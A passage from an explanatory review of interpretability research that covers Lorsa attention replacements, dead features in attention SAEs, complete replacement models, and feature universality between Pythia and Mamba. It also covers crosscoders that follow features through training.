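- ends in 4, 5 or 6,
- ends in 6, 7 or 8.

The last two conditions both hold only for numbers ending in 6, and 36 is the only such number from 27 to 43. For the second number, one head responds to numbers ending in 2, another to 55–99 and another to 38–63, and only 62 fits all three.

No single head represents "36". The model appears to combine several rough tests, which fits earlier findings about how neurons handle arithmetic. The heads only fetch the two numbers, so the example doesn't explain how the model adds them.

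The heads are also less regular outside this template. In ordinary text, the 27–43 head is described as responding to numbers "near 30", and the head for 6, 7 and 8 as responding to numbers ending in 7 and sometimes 6. The head that detects a second number ending in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. This head may be one unit with a complicated rule, or Lorsa may not have fully separated several units.

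### Is one dimension the right size?

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a similar approach. They trained a wide layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer, using a penalty that favours simple QK and OV circuits. They found some interpretable heads, including ones that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy and training was hard to improve. They concluded that the approach could probably work, "but not easily". Lorsa avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the size of each circuit in advance, whereas Jermyn and colleagues relied on the penalty to set it, which left them more settings to tune.

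A fixed size may not suit every attention unit, though. The Anthropic researchers grouped their features by which heads carried them. They expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying, but group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. This suggests that some attention units move one kind of information and others move many. Lorsa has to cut a broad unit into one-dimensional pieces, so the separate induction heads for "you", last names and Italian may be parts of one mechanism. Shared QK weights could keep such pieces together, but every group of heads that shares weights has the same size, whatever the size of the mechanism.

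The two teams agree more closely about QK circuits. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional QK features, but couldn't match the original patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. They suspect that one dimension is not enough. Lorsa also loses accuracy when its queries and keys have fewer dimensions, which supports their suspicion. The Lorsa team suggests that induction may need several dimensions because it has to match many different previous tokens.

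Anthropic also found evidence that attention units extend across layers. One SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so it would split such a unit or miss part of it. Zhengfu He and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also report that their early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through their queries and keys, as the two heads of an induction circuit do. The ICLR version reports "clean global circuits" in a toy Transformer whose original parts were all replaced with sparse ones.

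Lorsa's reconstruction error tends to be large on the same tokens and in the same layers as the error of an SAE trained on the same attention outputs, and to point in similar directions. Both methods may therefore be missing the same part of the computation.

### Why so many heads never activate

Most of the heads in the 2025 Lorsa paper were inactive, as were most features in SAEs trained on attention outputs. SAEs of the same size trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream have few dead features when configured properly. To explain this, Wang, Ge and colleagues argue in OpenMOSS's August 2025 paper, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, that attention layers write into a small part of the available space.

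They measured this with the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. If $\sigma_k$ is the amount of variation along the $k$-th main direction of the data, then

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad\qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of activations spreads across. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranges from 1, if the activations vary along a single line, to 4,096, if they vary equally in all dimensions. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of this maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

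Another test suggests an even smaller space. The researchers removed the output of the attention block in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the most important. They recovered more than 99% of the lost performance with 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600. The same recovery took 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The later version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, presented at ICML 2026, traces the effect to heads that write into overlapping subspaces.

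Training normally starts each feature in a random direction. If the data occupies only part of the space, many features start out pointing largely away from it and may never become active; these are called dead features. Among OpenMOSS's Llama Scope SAEs, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features. The paper's remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, finds the main directions of the data and projects every feature's starting direction onto the space they span. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, and training continues as usual.

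For an SAE with one million features on Llama's attention outputs, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%. With the new starting directions alone, many features still died at that size, so the team also had to switch to SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates a parameter only when its gradient is non-zero. A common alternative, an extra loss term that revives dead features, left fewer dead than the new starting directions did without SparseAdam. But its reconstructions were worse, so the revived features seem to have contributed little.

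The method also works for Lorsa. Wang and colleagues divided the Lorsa heads into one group per original head, started each group in the directions its original head reads and writes, and copied that head's QK weights. With 32,768 Lorsa heads, this sharply reduced the number of dead heads and improved accuracy, which suggests that poor starting directions are part of the problem. Wang and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is still unresolved and that the method helps little where activations already fill most of the space.

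### Complete replacement models

Anthropic's circuit tracing shows why a readable version of attention would be useful. Like the method of Ge and colleagues, it replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention weights fixed. Its graphs link the features active on one prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs show that information moved between two tokens but not why it moved.

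Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, which only shows that the model copied the name. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter "B" but not how it chose B.

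To fill this gap, the Anthropic researchers split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as OpenMOSS had done in Othello-GPT. In the Sally example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle were among the main contributors. When the team removed these features from the first "Sally" only for computing the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

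In OpenMOSS's complete replacement models (CRMs), from February 2026, transcoders replace the MLPs and Lorsa replaces the attention layers, so attention gets its own nodes in the graph. In an MLP-only graph, an arrow between distant layers adds up every route through the attention heads in between, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance. A Lorsa node marks the layer where information moved, and its z pattern shows which tokens the information came from.

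Llama Scope 2 provides the dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer and 64 active per token. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, illustrate the release with a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For each Lorsa node, the site runs QK tracing, which lists the features that made the head attend from one token to another. It ranks pairs of features, one at each token, and single features, presumably by their total over all partners. Lorsa heads that share QK weights also share their attention scores, so the list explains the whole group's attention and can't be used to tell its members apart.

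These graphs may not be faithful to the model. Kamath and colleagues tried two other replacements for attention layers, including multitoken transcoders, and found that errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. They switched to SAEs on the residual stream, which reduced the errors but made the links through MLPs non-linear again. CRMs keep those links linear but may accumulate errors in the same way, since Lorsa also leaves some of each layer's output unexplained.

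*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Anthropic's replacement model matches the original exactly on a given prompt because its error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. The matching output therefore doesn't show how much the transcoders capture. The replacement score is a better measure, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of the input tokens' influence on the answer that passes through no error nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the release page for Llama Scope 2, doesn't give this score for the Qwen3-1.7B graphs.

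## Comparing features between architectures and during training

The models discussed so far were all fully trained Transformers. In two other papers, OpenMOSS looked for the same features in a different architecture and followed features through a training run.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, tested the universality hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. If it is true, findings about one model should often carry over to others, and researchers may not have to start again with every new architecture. The team compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a state-space model of similar size.

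### How Mamba differs from a Transformer

In place of attention, Mamba carries a running state, a fixed-size set of numbers that each layer updates at every token. A Mamba layer works in three steps:

1. A local convolution mixes information from token $i$ and the three tokens before it into a vector $c_i$.
2. The layer updates its state: $h_i = F_a(c_i) \cdot h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$. Here $F_a$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $F_b$ controls what the layer adds.
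3. The layer reads an output from the state, multiplies it by a gate calculated from the current token, and adds the result to the residual stream.

These steps replace both attention and the MLP, so Mamba has no real counterpart to a Transformer's MLP neurons. But both models have a residual stream, so researchers can train SAEs on each and compare the features.

### Matching features by correlation

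The two models share a tokenizer, their training data and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and recorded each feature's activations on the same 1 million tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, they then found the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations follow it most closely:

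$$\mathrm{MPPC}_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's activation on each token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation. The score, called max pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC), is 1 if the two features always rise and fall in proportion.

The best of about 590,000 candidates will match fairly well by luck alone. At the other end, two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn exactly the same features. The researchers therefore ran three other comparisons:

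| Pythia's features compared with | Mean MPPC |
|---|---|
| Random features, as many and as sparse as Mamba's | below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95. Single neurons matched much less well, with a mean of 0.291 between Pythia's MLP neurons and activations inside Mamba's layers, against 0.078 at random.

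Some of these figures differ from those in the October 2024 preprint, in which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used a different text dataset. They reported means of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, with over 30% of features above 0.95. They also wrote that neurons showed almost no similarity, which the later figures contradict.

Matching features also tend to occur at similar relative depths. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually has its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba.

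The main result held when Wang and colleagues changed the text, the size and type of the SAEs, and the size of the models. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the mean was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for a second Pythia. In every variation, Mamba scored only about 0.02 to 0.06 below the second Pythia. The results for RWKV, another recurrent architecture, were weaker. Pythia's features averaged 0.61 when matched with RWKV's, and the average was only 0.49 in the reverse direction. The preprint suggests that SAE training may explain these lower scores, but this is untested.

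### How far the scores support universality

The features with the highest scores are mostly simple, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features often match only loosely. For example, one Pythia feature responds to kinds of written works, such as hymns and treatises, while its best match in Mamba responds to words about books, videos and events. The two have a similar theme but respond most strongly to different examples, so their correlation is only about 0.36.

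Complex features also match less well between two Pythia models. To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues took each feature's matching score with Mamba and subtracted its score with the second Pythia. The difference was within 0.05 of zero for more than 60% of features, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. On this measure, changing the architecture adds little to the effect of changing the seed.

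However, this subtraction favours Mamba. The best match for a Pythia feature comes from 24 layers in Mamba but only 12 in the second Pythia, and extra candidates can only raise the best score. The random baseline accounts for Mamba's larger number of features, but the comparison between seeds does not. The bias may be small, because Mamba's features averaged 0.74 when the team matched in the other direction and searched only Pythia's 12 layers. But Mamba has a larger share of simple features, which could also explain that average. Repeating the comparison with half of Mamba's layers would give a clearer answer.

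The study also lacks a comparison with an untrained model. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token, and both models split text into the same tokens. A feature for the word "the" could therefore match across the models even if they had learned little in common.

This method may miss the features that differ between the architectures. SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and Wang and colleagues say that rare ones might behave differently. They found no feature specific to one architecture, but they attribute this partly to the metric, which can't distinguish a feature with no counterpart from one with an abstract counterpart. Features scoring below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning. This cutoff is imprecise, though, since one pair is labelled "concept of being" among the paper's meaningful examples but also appears among its uninterpretable ones.

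A later independent study by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, adds little. They compared Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens, using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are "aligned" with a Pythia feature, but they set the threshold at 0.35 after seeing that every score fell between 0.23 and 0.41. Even the best pair therefore overlapped on less than half of the tokens that activated either feature. Two unrelated features that were each active on a random half of all tokens would score 0.33. The result needs a random baseline, which Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge they did not have.

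### Induction in Mamba

Similar features could still belong to different circuits. Wang and colleagues therefore studied how Mamba performs induction. They used path patching on random sequences of the form [A][B] ... [A], with the two [A]s 8 to 128 tokens apart, and traced the circuit backwards:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered B's logit by about 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a much weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.
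2. Within layer 17, they replaced the convolution's output at one position at a time. Only the position after B mattered, where B's logit fell by about 9 to 17.
3. They then replaced the convolution's inputs. B's logit fell sharply when they changed the information about B at B's position, or the information about A at A's position.

The convolution therefore combines A and B, and the layer writes the result into its state one token after B. Wang and colleagues call this delay the Off-by-One motif. The delay is odd because the convolution already has access to both tokens at B.

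The researchers saw the same delay in the "Mary and John" task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had reported it a few months earlier in a similar task with a 370-million-parameter Mamba. In that model, the convolution in layer 39 moves names one position forward. Neither team knows why the delay occurs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers "implement the same induction algorithm". This is reasonable if the algorithm is to join A to B, store the pair and look it up when A returns. But Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* that the models carry out these steps differently. They trained small two-layer models to look up pairs, for example to predict "3" after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". They then corrupted the first C and restored the original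 activation at a single position between the two layers.

In the Transformer, restoring it at the "3" raised the probability of the correct answer from about 5% to 100%, because the first layer had stored the C there for the second layer to find. In Mamba, restoring it there had almost no effect, but restoring it at the final C returned the probability to its original 90%, because the first layer had already done the whole lookup.

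Mamba still depended on its convolution and failed when the convolution covered fewer than two tokens. In all but one of the trained Mambas, the convolution did not store the C at the "3" as a Transformer would, which fits the Off-by-One motif. On a harder task in which the paired tokens need not be adjacent, a Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer method like the Transformer's. The architecture therefore seems to influence, but not fully determine, which method a model learns.

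Wang and colleagues also did not measure how similar the two circuits are, so their comparison is only qualitative, as they acknowledge. Their patching shows how A and B enter the state, but not how the model retrieves B from everything else stored there when it reaches the second A.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself raises the same matching problem. Researchers could train a separate SAE on each saved snapshot, but SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this makes tracking a feature from one SAE to the next error-prone.

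Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this by using a crosscoder, which has one set of features for all snapshots:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_E^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_E\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_D^{\theta} f(x) + b_D^{\theta}$$

Here $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation of snapshot $\theta$ at token $x$, and $\sigma$ is a JumpReLU. The encoder combines the activations from all snapshots into one list of feature activations, $f(x)$. Each snapshot has its own decoder, so a feature's direction can change between snapshots.

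The length of a feature's decoder direction for a snapshot, called its decoder norm, indicates how strong the feature is in that snapshot. The sparsity penalty grows with this norm, so training shrinks it wherever the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activation. To check this measure, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from each snapshot's activations when a feature was active. The classifiers made fewer errors when the norm was larger, with a mean correlation of −0.87. For a similar design, *Learning to Read Out* warns that only the shape of a feature's norm curve is meaningful, not its height.

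The team trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 and 32,768 features respectively. They used 32 of the 154 public snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000. The crosscoders reconstructed each snapshot's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that snapshot alone.

### When features form

Most features followed one of two patterns. "Initialization features" existed before any training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. "Emergent features" started to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for nearly all the remaining snapshots.

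Most features in Pythia-160M's first two layers are initialization features, which fits earlier evidence that early layers mainly represent single tokens. This makes it more important that the Mamba comparison did not include an untrained model, since some of the easiest matches may not depend on training.

Features also change direction sharply around step 1,000. Their directions before and after are nearly perpendicular, and they rotate more slowly from then on. The timing is approximate because Pythia has no public snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. Ge and colleagues found a similar turning point with two other seeds of Pythia-160M and with a version of GPT-2. The turning point also remained when they used different text or half as many snapshots.

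The model's loss falls quickly before most features form. The researchers suggest that the model first learns how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs, and only then builds features in superposition. Two results support this explanation: the model's predictions quickly came to match those frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value possible using them alone.

More complex features tend to appear later in training, though the trend is weak. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features mostly formed between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, in which induction relies on previous-token information. Across 100 features that Claude Sonnet 4 rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and the step at which a feature was strongest was only 0.31.

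Some of these dates may also depend on the crosscoder. In Pythia-160M, three features respond to long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept among more features, but almost exactly one of them was present in any snapshot after step 2,000. A feature that seems to vanish may therefore have a near-copy that takes over. Ge and colleagues say such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active very often. They think it may reflect small changes in when the feature activates.

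### Do these features affect behaviour?

To find out which features matter for a task, Ge and colleagues scored them by activation times gradient, much as the group had done for GPT-2 Small. They then removed either the top features or all the others.

One task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model seems to have changed its method. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random features had far less effect.

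The main text describes this result as holding for every task, but an appendix reports an exception. On the "Mary and John" task, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a parallel study, compares three snapshots at a time and measures how much each feature's estimated effect on a task changes between them. This measures a feature's importance more directly than its decoder norm does, because a feature with a large norm may have little effect on a particular task.

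### Crosscoders for different models

A crosscoder can also compare separately trained models. Wang and colleagues warned that such comparisons might show false differences, because two features for the same concept can respond most strongly to different examples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses part of this problem with steering, or changing a feature's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The study compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

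*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary one. The researchers have not yet checked what those features mean, and they say crosscoders need significant changes to capture differences between such models well. Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model are all Transformers, so comparing them is a weaker test of universality than comparing Pythia with Mamba.
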